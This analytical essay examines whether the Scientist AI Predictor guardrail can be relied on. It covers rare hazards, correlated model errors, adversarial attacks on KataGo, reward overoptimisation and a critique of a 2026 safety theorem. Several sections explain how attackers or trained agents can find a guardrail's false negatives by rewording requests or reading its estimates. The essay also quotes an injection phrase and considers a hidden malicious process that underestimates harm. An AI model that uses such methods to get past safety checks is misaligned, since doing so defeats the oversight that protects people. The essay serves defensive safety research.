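The same problem arises for individual types of hazard within the safety set. If a type makes up a fraction r of the safety weight τ_s, the bound for that type is e/(τ_s r). If a safety weight of 1 per cent is spread evenly over 1,000 types, each gets one part in 100,000 of the total weight, which is the frequency in the original example. Raising τ_s to 50 per cent makes the bound fifty times tighter, but raising it further can at most halve the bound again, because the weights have to add up to 1. Designers could give more weight to the worst hazards,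 but they would have to know which ones those are and give less weight to others.

Hazards that nobody has listed are harder to cover in training. The requirement formally includes them, since its definition of a safety query does not depend on anyone having thought of the danger. Developers can also write the queries without a complete list of dangers, because a program can turn any situation into a query about how likely harm is if the system releases its answer. But if the program never generates a situation in which two particular chemicals meet, queries about that situation have no weight in training. Query frequencies can also change after training. If a new technology makes some type of query 1,000 times as common as it was in training, the network's errors on that type contribute 1,000 times as much to the loss in deployment.

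### Facts that appear once

Developers can estimate how often a system will meet something new without knowing what it will be. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and recent work relies on it to study hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently.

If 200 of the 1,000 observations in a sample are each the only one of their kind, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The estimate comes from setting aside one observation at random and treating it as the next one. The other 999 include none of its kind exactly when it is one of the 200, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

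*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the idea to arbitrary facts, which a learner cannot infer from other data. Language models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it. An obscure person's birthday may appear in one document or none. The paper gives a lower bound on errors based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once.

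*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar bound, in which a model's rate of false statements is at least the estimated share of facts missing from the training data, minus a term for miscalibration and some further corrections. If half of all posts about who did what, when, where and why occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the such posts it writes. But most titles of academic articles appear in many places, so the missing share is low and there is no statistical reason for a model to have to invent them.

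These theorems apply to models that produce statements, so they do not show that a Predictor would have large residual errors on rare facts. If a Predictor is asked whether an unknown person was born on 3 March, it can give a probability of 1/365. The posterior would give the same probability, so the excess loss is zero. The uncertainty comes from scarce data, and more compute cannot remove it.

The counting method is still useful for a guardrail. Suppose developers sort 100,000 logged safety queries by type of hazard and find 500 types that occur only once. About 0.5 per cent of future safety queries should then concern types missing from the log. A system that handles 10,000 safety queries a day would at first receive about 50 such queries a day. The Predictor would have to generalise from other hazards to answer them, because training would never have corrected its answers on these types.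 The estimate assumes that future queries come from the same source as the logged ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types are or how well the Predictor would handle them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test set of 1,000 queries will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but it may contain queries that come close to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these queries to predict failures at a larger scale. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still comply once in a million attempts at the same query. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they can measure it even when every answer they sample is harmless.

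The method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c n^(−k)

for some constants c and k. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same factor. The researchers fit the constants to the ten highest values in a test and extrapolate. In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows, and the remaining rows follow from the formula.

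| Share of queries above the value | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

The test would show nothing alarming, yet among a million queries the developer should expect a prompt with about a one-in-fifteen chance of producing a harmful answer. Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

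In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each. They tested two Claude models, now several generations old, and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent were.

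They compared this with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries. Such a curve can fit most of the queries well and still be badly wrong about the extremes. The simpler method underestimated the worst query 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the method based on the ten highest values. In forecasting how many queries would exceed a given probability, it was typically off by a factor of several thousand, while the other method was usually within a factor of ten.

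Applying this to a Predictor would take an extra step, because nobody knows the posterior, so developers can't check an answer's distance from it as easily as they can check whether a model has given out a recipe for a poison. They could instead measure errors on questions with known answers, such as mathematical statements or questions about simulated worlds, and extrapolate from the largest errors. That would probably catch failures that are extreme versions of common errors. But a failure with a separate cause, such as a missing theory about one kind of virus, might not show up among the ten largest errors if the test has no questions about that virus.

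Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model to find errors, which their forecasts do not cover.

### Shared errors and random errors

High-stakes queries can account for far more than their share of the error only if something makes the network err on many of them together. A missing theory would do this. For example, a network that has not learned that a family of compounds is toxic will underestimate the danger in every query about them. No Predictor has been trained, so we cannot examine one for such patterns, but several studies have looked for them in language models.

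In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In one dataset, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had been picked at random. In another, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Under the rough assumption that joint errors either have a shared cause or are random guesses, these figures imply that 40 per cent of joint errors in the first dataset and 34 per cent in the second had a shared cause.

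Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also made mistakes more like each other's than inaccurate models did, even when they had different makers and architectures. This affects testing, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake.

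*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 problems. If their errors had been independent, practically no problem would have been missed by all of them, even if each model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time. If the models had guessed at random on these 160 problems, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The observed share varied widely, from about that level up to 100 per cent.

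*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on its benchmark: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

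Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the similarity. Test writers often make the wrong options tempting, and a tempting option attracts different models for the same reason it attracts people. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, accurate models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Neither effect seems likely to account for all of it.

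Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a conclusion that appears to point the other way. They asked whether advanced models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. To find out, they put the same question to the same model at least 30 times, usually with different random seeds and, on some tests, different worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts:

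error = bias² + variance.

This is the bias-variance split that Nagler used, applied to repeated answers instead of random datasets. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

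Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

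The two sets of results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared different models on one question, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts by one model. A model's answers to a difficult question can vary between attempts and still tend towards the same wrong option as other models' answers. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so if a larger model cuts its bias by 90 per cent and its variance by half, its errors become more incoherent even though both parts have shrunk.

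For a Predictor, bias matters more than variance. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor is a fixed function that gives each query one number, so repeating a query gives the same answer. The Explainer adds some randomness, but in a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E and left the bias unchanged. A Predictor could therefore use averaging to reduce the random errors that dominate long reasoning, but not the systematic ones.

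The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses errors coordinated towards a harmful goal, but systematic errors can do more damage than scattered ones even without such coordination. Suppose that two guardrails have the same average loss and each wrongly passes 1 per cent of dangerous actions. One misses actions at random, so people facing any particular hazard are still protected 99 per cent of the time. The other misses every action involving one type of hazard, so people facing that hazard have no protection.

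Shared errors also make a second guardrail less useful. If each guardrail passes one dangerous action in 100 and they fail independently, both pass the same one only once in 10,000 times. If the second fails in 60 per cent of the cases where the first does, both pass it about once in 170 times. The 60 per cent is an assumption, not the figure from Kim and colleagues, whose measure applies only to cases where both models are already wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match.

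Instead of going by majority vote, a guardrail can block an action whenever any one of its models flags it as dangerous. This is much like the rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which follows the most pessimistic plausible theory. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time. That is little help in answering a legal question, because nobody knows in advance which model is right, but a guardrail needs only one model to flag the danger. If the models made the same pattern of errors when judging danger, all 15 together would miss only 1.6 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best model alone. But the rule also causes more false alarms, and if each model wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe actions, independently of the others, the guardrail will block 54 per cent of them.

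## What happens when something searches for the remaining errors

The error rates discussed so far assume that queries do not depend on how the Predictor will answer them. This assumption often fails for a guardrail, because the person or program behind a blocked request can reword it and try again. Errors are therefore overrepresented among the requests that eventually pass.

Suppose that a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in a million, and that these false negatives are independent of one another. The small chances add up, as they do for rare harmful answers from a language model, so someone who tries N different versions of an action succeeds at least once with probability

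1 − (1 − 10^−6)^N.

For a million versions this is about 0.63, and for three million it is about 0.95. The Predictor and its failure rate on a randomly drawn action are the same in both cases.

Convergence in probability gives little protection against such a search, because it concerns a fixed query distribution. Suppose that the failure rate after t training steps is 1/t, and that attackers, who also benefit from cheaper computing, try t versions of a query. The failure rate goes to zero, as the accuracy assumption of Bengio and colleagues requires, but the attackers' chance of success stays near 0.63. It would go to zero only if the failure rate fell faster than the number of attempts grew. Uniform convergence would be enough, because once the largest error is smaller than the guardrail's safety margin, no search can find an error large enough to defeat the guardrail.

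Real errors are not independent, which can help either side. If the million versions paraphrase one request of a type the Predictor handles well, they may all fail. But if one version succeeds because the network has missed a theory about some hazard, similar requests will probably succeed too, and the attacker can reuse the discovery.

Search can also be much faster than random trial if the system reveals its estimates. Suppose an attacker can choose between two options for each of 20 details when describing an action, which gives about a million possible descriptions. If each detail separately raises or lowers the log-odds of the estimated harm, the attacker can change one detail at a time and find the description with the lowest estimate in only 21 queries. The attacker learns less from each query if the system reveals only whether it blocked the action.

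### Attackers, agents and ordinary selection

Training can find errors that an attacker would look for, even when no one intends harm. Suppose developers train a trading agent by rewarding it for profit, but not for trades that the guardrail blocks. If the Predictor underestimates the harm of some profitable fraudulent trades and the guardrail allows them, training will reinforce those trades. This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a guardrail, and training may include millions of attempts.

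Even a one-off choice between options can have this effect. Suppose an engineer uses the Predictor to estimate the risk of 100 designs and builds the one with the lowest estimate. Every design has a risk of 0.02 under the posterior, and the Predictor's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block a randomly chosen design about 92 per cent of the time. But the lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 0.006, so the chosen design almost always passes. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse: the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose error makes it look better than it is, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated.

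The exact posterior does not have this problem. If P_n gives a design a risk of 0.006, that is the right degree of belief given the prior and the data, however many other designs the engineer compared it with. Selection exploits only the part of the residual error that differs between designs. An error common to all the designs leaves their ranking unchanged, although it may push all their estimated risks below the threshold. If the Predictor overlooks a hazard in one small group of designs, the selected design is likely to come from that group.

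The Scientist AI design itself includes some selection. A forecast can influence what it describes, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, so any of several answers may turn out accurate if the system releases it. Bengio and colleagues let the software around the Predictor, which they call the Scaffold, choose among such answers, and it may prefer the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. They require the selection criteria to be explicit and audited. The curse is mild when there are few candidates. If the errors are normal, the lower of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, compared with 2.5 for the lowest of 100 and 4.9 for the lowest of a million.

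### When stricter selection stops helping

Despite the curse, choosing the option with the best estimate usually beats choosing at random. Whether it keeps helping as the search widens depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that half of a large pool of options are safe, with a true safety score of 3, and half are dangerous, with a true score of 0. An estimator adds an independent random error to each score, and a user accepts only options with an estimated score above a cut-off c. If G(x) is the probability that an error exceeds x, the ratio of safe to dangerous options among those accepted is

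G(c − 3) / G(c).

As the cut-off rises, this ratio grows without limit for normally distributed errors but approaches 1 for power-law errors, so in the power-law case the accepted options end up no safer than the pool. The table compares normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and power-law errors that exceed x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

| Cut-off | Dangerous share with normal errors | Dangerous share with power-law errors |
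| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6% |
| 6 | Below 0.0001% | 20% |
| 10 | Below 0.0001% | 33% |
| 100 | Below 0.0001% | 48% |

With power-law errors, a cut-off of 4 removes most of the dangerous options. Raising it further increases the dangerous share of the remaining options again, because an extremely high score usually comes from an extremely large error. If large errors are also more common among dangerous options, the share that is dangerous can end up higher than in the original pool.

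Bengio and colleagues' accuracy assumption limits how often errors exceed a tolerance but not how large those errors are, so it does not determine which column a Predictor would resemble. The Predictor's limited numerical precision caps its error in log-odds, but a rare blind spot with an error near that cap could still dominate the results of a wide search.

Language models show a similar rise and fall when developers optimise them against a learned score. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true score at every stage. It rose at first and then declined. The curve has the form

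R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted language model and the original. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on the amount of data used to train it. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at about d = 4.5, and by d = 12.2 the model is no better than it was before the optimisation. Anyone who watched only the reward model's score would see no sign of the decline.

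*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, so developers cannot use their results to estimate how much more data would postpone the decline by a given amount. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted well. One suspected cause was that models learn to favour simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

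These experiments measured text quality, and the gold score was only a stand-in for human judgement. They are still relevant to guardrails, because an agent trained to get its actions past the Predictor would be optimising against a learned estimate, as these language models were.

### Losing positions in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a test in which the system's average ability is not in doubt. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network learns to suggest moves and estimate the probability of winning by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the number of search steps is called its number of visits.

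Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

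Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it won by exploiting a type of position that KataGo misjudges, not by being good at Go.

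Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its public release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses before their directed search. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. The adversary itself did much less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

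In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues responded by training the adversary further against the improved network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions in the same way. They also tried a stronger defence, training KataGo and an adversary alternately for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports another result at a higher number of visits. All the adversaries in the table use some form of the ring attack.

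| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
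| May 2024, trained on further attacks | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine alternating rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine alternating rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The table shows that defences which nearly eliminated a known attack failed against a new variant. Humans find the variants similar and equally easy to counter. The table does not show that KataGo became weaker between December 2023 and May 2024, because the rows use different adversaries. The adversary in the last row used less than 5 per cent of the compute that went into the system it beat. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones repeatedly. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

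Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from KataGo's network design, which is best suited to local patterns. They trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

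Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In 720 games that started from ring positions, the original adversary beat their network 24 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent against a conventional network of the same depth. However, they did not train a new adversary against the improved network, which was the test KataGo's defences had failed.

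Wang and colleagues did find that retraining the adversary against the defended network took more compute for each gain in win rate than attacking the undefended one had, and they consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. A Predictor with broader training might also have fewer gaps than KataGo, which learned from games against itself and was never trained to match a posterior over every position that a strange opponent might create. But Go has fixed rules and limited legal moves, and the defenders knew which attack they had to stop. A guardrail that judges actions described in ordinary language would face far more varied inputs.

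### Robustness from longer reasoning

Searching longer before each move made KataGo harder to beat. Increasing the visits about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million, lowered the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent, but a single move with 10 million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Results for language models are more encouraging. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. When the models reasoned for longer, a wide range of attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate tended towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks, so the improvement came from the extra reasoning alone. In some important cases, though, more reasoning did not help.

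Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust, possibly because it gave the attacker more places to find something harmful. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the reasoning is not a complete solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and models that use external tools are vulnerable in other ways.

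This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could return the Explainer's intermediate statements with its answer so that people can inspect its reasoning. That would help auditors, but an attacker could use the same statements to see which considerations lowered the estimated harm. Developers could show the full reasoning to auditors and withhold it from users.

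Longer reasoning may also help least against unfamiliar hazards, where a guardrail most needs it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation improves robustness more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from extra computation. When the researchers weakened the attacks on less robust models, bringing the inputs closer to familiar data, those models began to benefit too. If the pattern holds for a Predictor, more reasoning will defend well against variations on known hazards but less well against unfamiliar ones.

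### Defences in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the scope of their 2026 guarantees, but they expect the design to be partly robust, mainly because of how it represents text. When the system reads a web page that contains the words "ignore previous instructions", it records that a particular source wrote those words and does not treat them as a command. This should help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. It helps less against a search for false negatives, because the attacker does not need the Predictor to follow any instructions. An accurate description of a dangerous action is enough if the Predictor underestimates the action's risk. Bengio and colleagues expect the same way of recording text to protect partly against poisoned training data, though they do not claim that it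 rules out every such attack.

The Predictor is also stateless: it keeps no memory of earlier queries. The proponents value this because it makes it harder for the Predictor to pursue a plan across many queries. But a fixed function is also easier to attack, because an error found once remains there to exploit again. A stateless Predictor also cannot detect by itself that someone has submitted 10,000 versions of the same request. The Scaffold can make up for this, because the design allows it to include past queries in the context that the guardrail uses.

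A search would take more attempts if the system could detect when its estimate is unreliable and abstain. If a separate error estimator independently caught 99 per cent of false negatives, an attacker would need about 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. As with a second guardrail, the gain is smaller if the estimator tends to fail on the same inputs as the Predictor.

Limiting the number of attempts is a simpler defence. At a failure rate of one in a million, 10,000 independent attempts give an attacker a 1 per cent chance of success, so an operator who suspends accounts after repeated blocked requests can keep the risk from any one account low. But someone with a copy of the Predictor could search for an error privately and submit only the request that works. Limits also do little about an agent that learns from the guardrail's decisions over millions of training attempts.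 Developers could train such an agent without the guardrail and apply it only when the agent is in use, so that training does not select for the Predictor's errors.

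## The 2026 argument that dangerous errors are rare at every stage of training

Developers will deploy an intermediate network from training, not the posterior it converges to in the limit, so Bengio and colleagues want a safety result that holds before training reaches that limit. Theorem 5.26, the main theorem of their 2026 paper, bounds the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at any given training step.

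The theorem concerns harm that requires many false negatives in a consistent pattern, and it does not require the Predictor to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues argue that a merely inaccurate network would almost never produce such a pattern by accident. Training should not steer towards one either, because it never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They compare the pattern to a needle in a haystack, which a searcher can find reliably only with some signal that they are getting closer.

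### Two numbers and a short proof

The starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly, so at each training step t there is a probability distribution ν_t over the Predictors that training could have produced. ν_0 is the distribution of untrained networks. D is the set of dangerous Predictors, those whose deployment risk a_H exceeds the designers' limit A_safe. A loss band B contains all Predictors whose scores under the training objective fall in one narrow interval, such as 0.10 to 0.11.

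R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training:

R_shell = max over all bands B of ν_0(D | B).

C_bad limits how much training can raise that share. Requirement 5.23 states that there is a finite C_bad such that, at every step and in every band,

ν_t(D | B) ≤ C_bad ν_0(D | B).

It also rules out that training reaches any set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The theorem then states that

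ν_t(D) ≤ C_bad R_shell.

For the proof, write the probability of a dangerous Predictor as an average over the bands, then apply the two definitions in turn:

ν_t(D) = Σ ν_t(B) ν_t(D | B) ≤ C_bad Σ ν_t(B) ν_0(D | B) ≤ C_bad R_shell.

The last step works because the band probabilities ν_t(B) add up to 1. The table shows an invented case.

| Loss band | Share of training runs in the band at step t | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share at step t |
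| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |
| Middle | 50% | 4 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |
| Low | 30% | 1 in 10 million | 10 in 10 million |

Training has raised the dangerous share by factors of 2, 5 and 10. If no other step is worse, C_bad is 10 and R_shell is 4 in 10 million, so the bound is their product, 40 in 10 million. The actual probability of a dangerous Predictor at this step is about 13 in 10 million.

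The bound applies to each step separately. The probability that a run passes through a dangerous Predictor can be higher, up to the number of steps times the bound. This matters if developers choose which version to deploy after seeing how the run went, instead of fixing the step in advance.

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic if Requirement 5.23 is assumed, so the safety case depends on whether the two numbers are small.

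### What the two numbers refer to

Requiring C_bad to be finite rules out almost nothing. Suppose one in a billion Predictors in every band is dangerous before training. A C_bad of one billion then satisfies the requirement even if training makes every Predictor dangerous, because a share cannot exceed 1. The resulting bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. With finitely many loss bands, some finite C_bad always exists, so the theorem is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell.

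At low loss, R_shell describes untrained networks that happen to have that loss, and almost none do. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, to within 0.01 nats. They put it at one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and the chance of drawing any network with an equally low loss must be higher, because many different networks would qualify. Even so, developers could hardly measure R_shell by drawing networks at random and keeping those with low loss.

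### Why coordinated errors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous Predictors with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that serious harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 safety-critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

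0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Even if training multiplied this share by 10^19,000, it would still be negligible. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

Appendix B of the paper gives a geometric version. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow that starts at the posterior, with one coordinate for each query. Predictors in the same loss band have about the same total error, so their arrows have similar lengths but different directions. Suppose there are d_B directions in all, and that m_H of them matter for the harm. A dangerous Predictor is one with an unusually large share of its squared error in those m_H directions. If every direction is equally likely, this share averages m_H/d_B, and the probability that it reaches a higher value v is at most

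exp[−(d_B/2) D(v ‖ m_H/d_B)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. With a million directions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1 per cent. The probability that it reaches 2 per cent is at most about 10^−850.

Real networks do not have equally likely directions, so Theorem B.10 adds three corrections:

ν_t(D | B) ≤ exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_BΨ_B].

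The last term is the rarity due to geometry. N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and K_B^μ measures how far real untrained networks depart from the idealised distribution. K_B(t) measures how much training then concentrates on dangerous Predictors.

Appendix B.2 defines K_B(t) in terms of the features that training can respond to, such as gradients, the curvature of the loss, and the internal state of the training algorithm. It assumes that training favours some networks in a band over others only through these features. Suppose one network in a billion is dangerous overall, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those with unusually small gradients. The dangerous share is then a million times higher in that group, so K_B(t) is at least 13.8.

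Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to grow at most in proportion to m_H, not to the much larger d_B. Even that growth could cancel the chatbot figure of 10^−20,000, which is about e^(−4.6 × 10,000), if K_B(t) reached 4.6 for each of the 10,000 errors. The argument therefore succeeds only if the geometric term grows with d_B.

Their optimism about K_B(t) rests on a symmetry called consequence-invariance. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after deployment, decides between two outcomes. Training should then treat a Predictor whose answers favour one outcome exactly as it treats the mirror-image Predictor whose answers favour the other. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor that respects the mirror symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 without steering it equally towards −5, although it could steer it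 towards 0. The symmetry removes any direct reward for causing a particular outcome, but a harmful pattern of errors could still accompany something that training does reward, such as a shortcut that improves most predictions.

The geometric argument is also fragile. Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous errors can stop being rare if harm-relevant errors line up with flat directions of the loss, in which a network's answers can change a lot while the loss changes little. In the example with a million directions, suppose that errors in the 10,000 harm-relevant directions have twice the variance of the others. The average share rises to 1.98 per cent, and the probability of reaching 2 per cent rises from below 10^−850 to about one in four. Rare hazards have little weight in an average loss, so one would expect errors about them to lie in flat directions. The required minimum weight for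 safety queries helps, but it does not guarantee much weight for any one hazard.

d_B also cannot be as large as Bengio and colleagues suggest, which is roughly the number of possible queries. A network with a billion weights cannot vary its answers to 10^4699 queries independently, because its possible sets of answers have at most a billion dimensions, and changing one weight can alter a vast number of answers at once.

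### One cause, many errors

The chatbot calculation gives a very different result if the errors share a cause. Suppose that one network in a million has a single fault that produces all 10,000 errors, such as lacking any theory of how users become dependent on a chatbot. The dangerous share is then at least one in a million, however improbable 10,000 separate errors would be. In cases between a single shared cause and fully independent errors, the number of causes matters more than the number of errors. If the harm requires ten independent faults, each with a probability of 1 per cent and each producing 1,000 of the errors, the dangerous share is 10^−20.

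The paper's definitions allow for this, because m_H counts only independent deviations. With a single fault, m_H would be 1, not 10,000. But Bengio and colleagues give no method for counting independent deviations in a real network, and the figure of 10^−20,000 depends on counting every error as an independent deviation.

Ignorance is a cause of dangerous errors that all untrained networks have in common. R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band, including the bands where most untrained networks lie. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting networks with estimates near 0.5, which they consider cautious because a false negative would require a low estimate of harm. That reasoning holds for a guardrail that blocks every action above a fixed probability of harm. But the paper's guardrail acts only on the estimated increase in harm, so it would approve every chatbot reply if the network's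 estimates were all about 0.5.

If the chatbot is dangerous without a guardrail, nearly all Predictors in those bands are therefore dangerous too. R_shell is then close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Designers could fix this by also setting a limit on the estimated probability of harm itself. Or they could apply the theorem only to bands whose loss is low enough for deployment, but it would then no longer cover every stage of training.

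A hidden plan would be another shared cause. In Appendix C.3, Bengio and colleagues consider whether the posterior itself might include a theory in which a malicious agent produced some of the data. They reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. They add that such a theory would make the guardrail more cautious, because it predicts the agent's harmful acts. Auditors could also discover the theory by asking the Predictor for explanations.

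These replies do not cover a malicious process that develops in the network's weights, gives innocent explanations and underestimates harm at the right moments. The paper classifies this as a deviation from the posterior. It argues that false explanations would conflict with the Predictor's other answers and raise the loss, and otherwise relies on the rarity argument. But errors on a few queries may barely raise an average loss, so the paper's argument here depends mostly on R_shell and C_bad.

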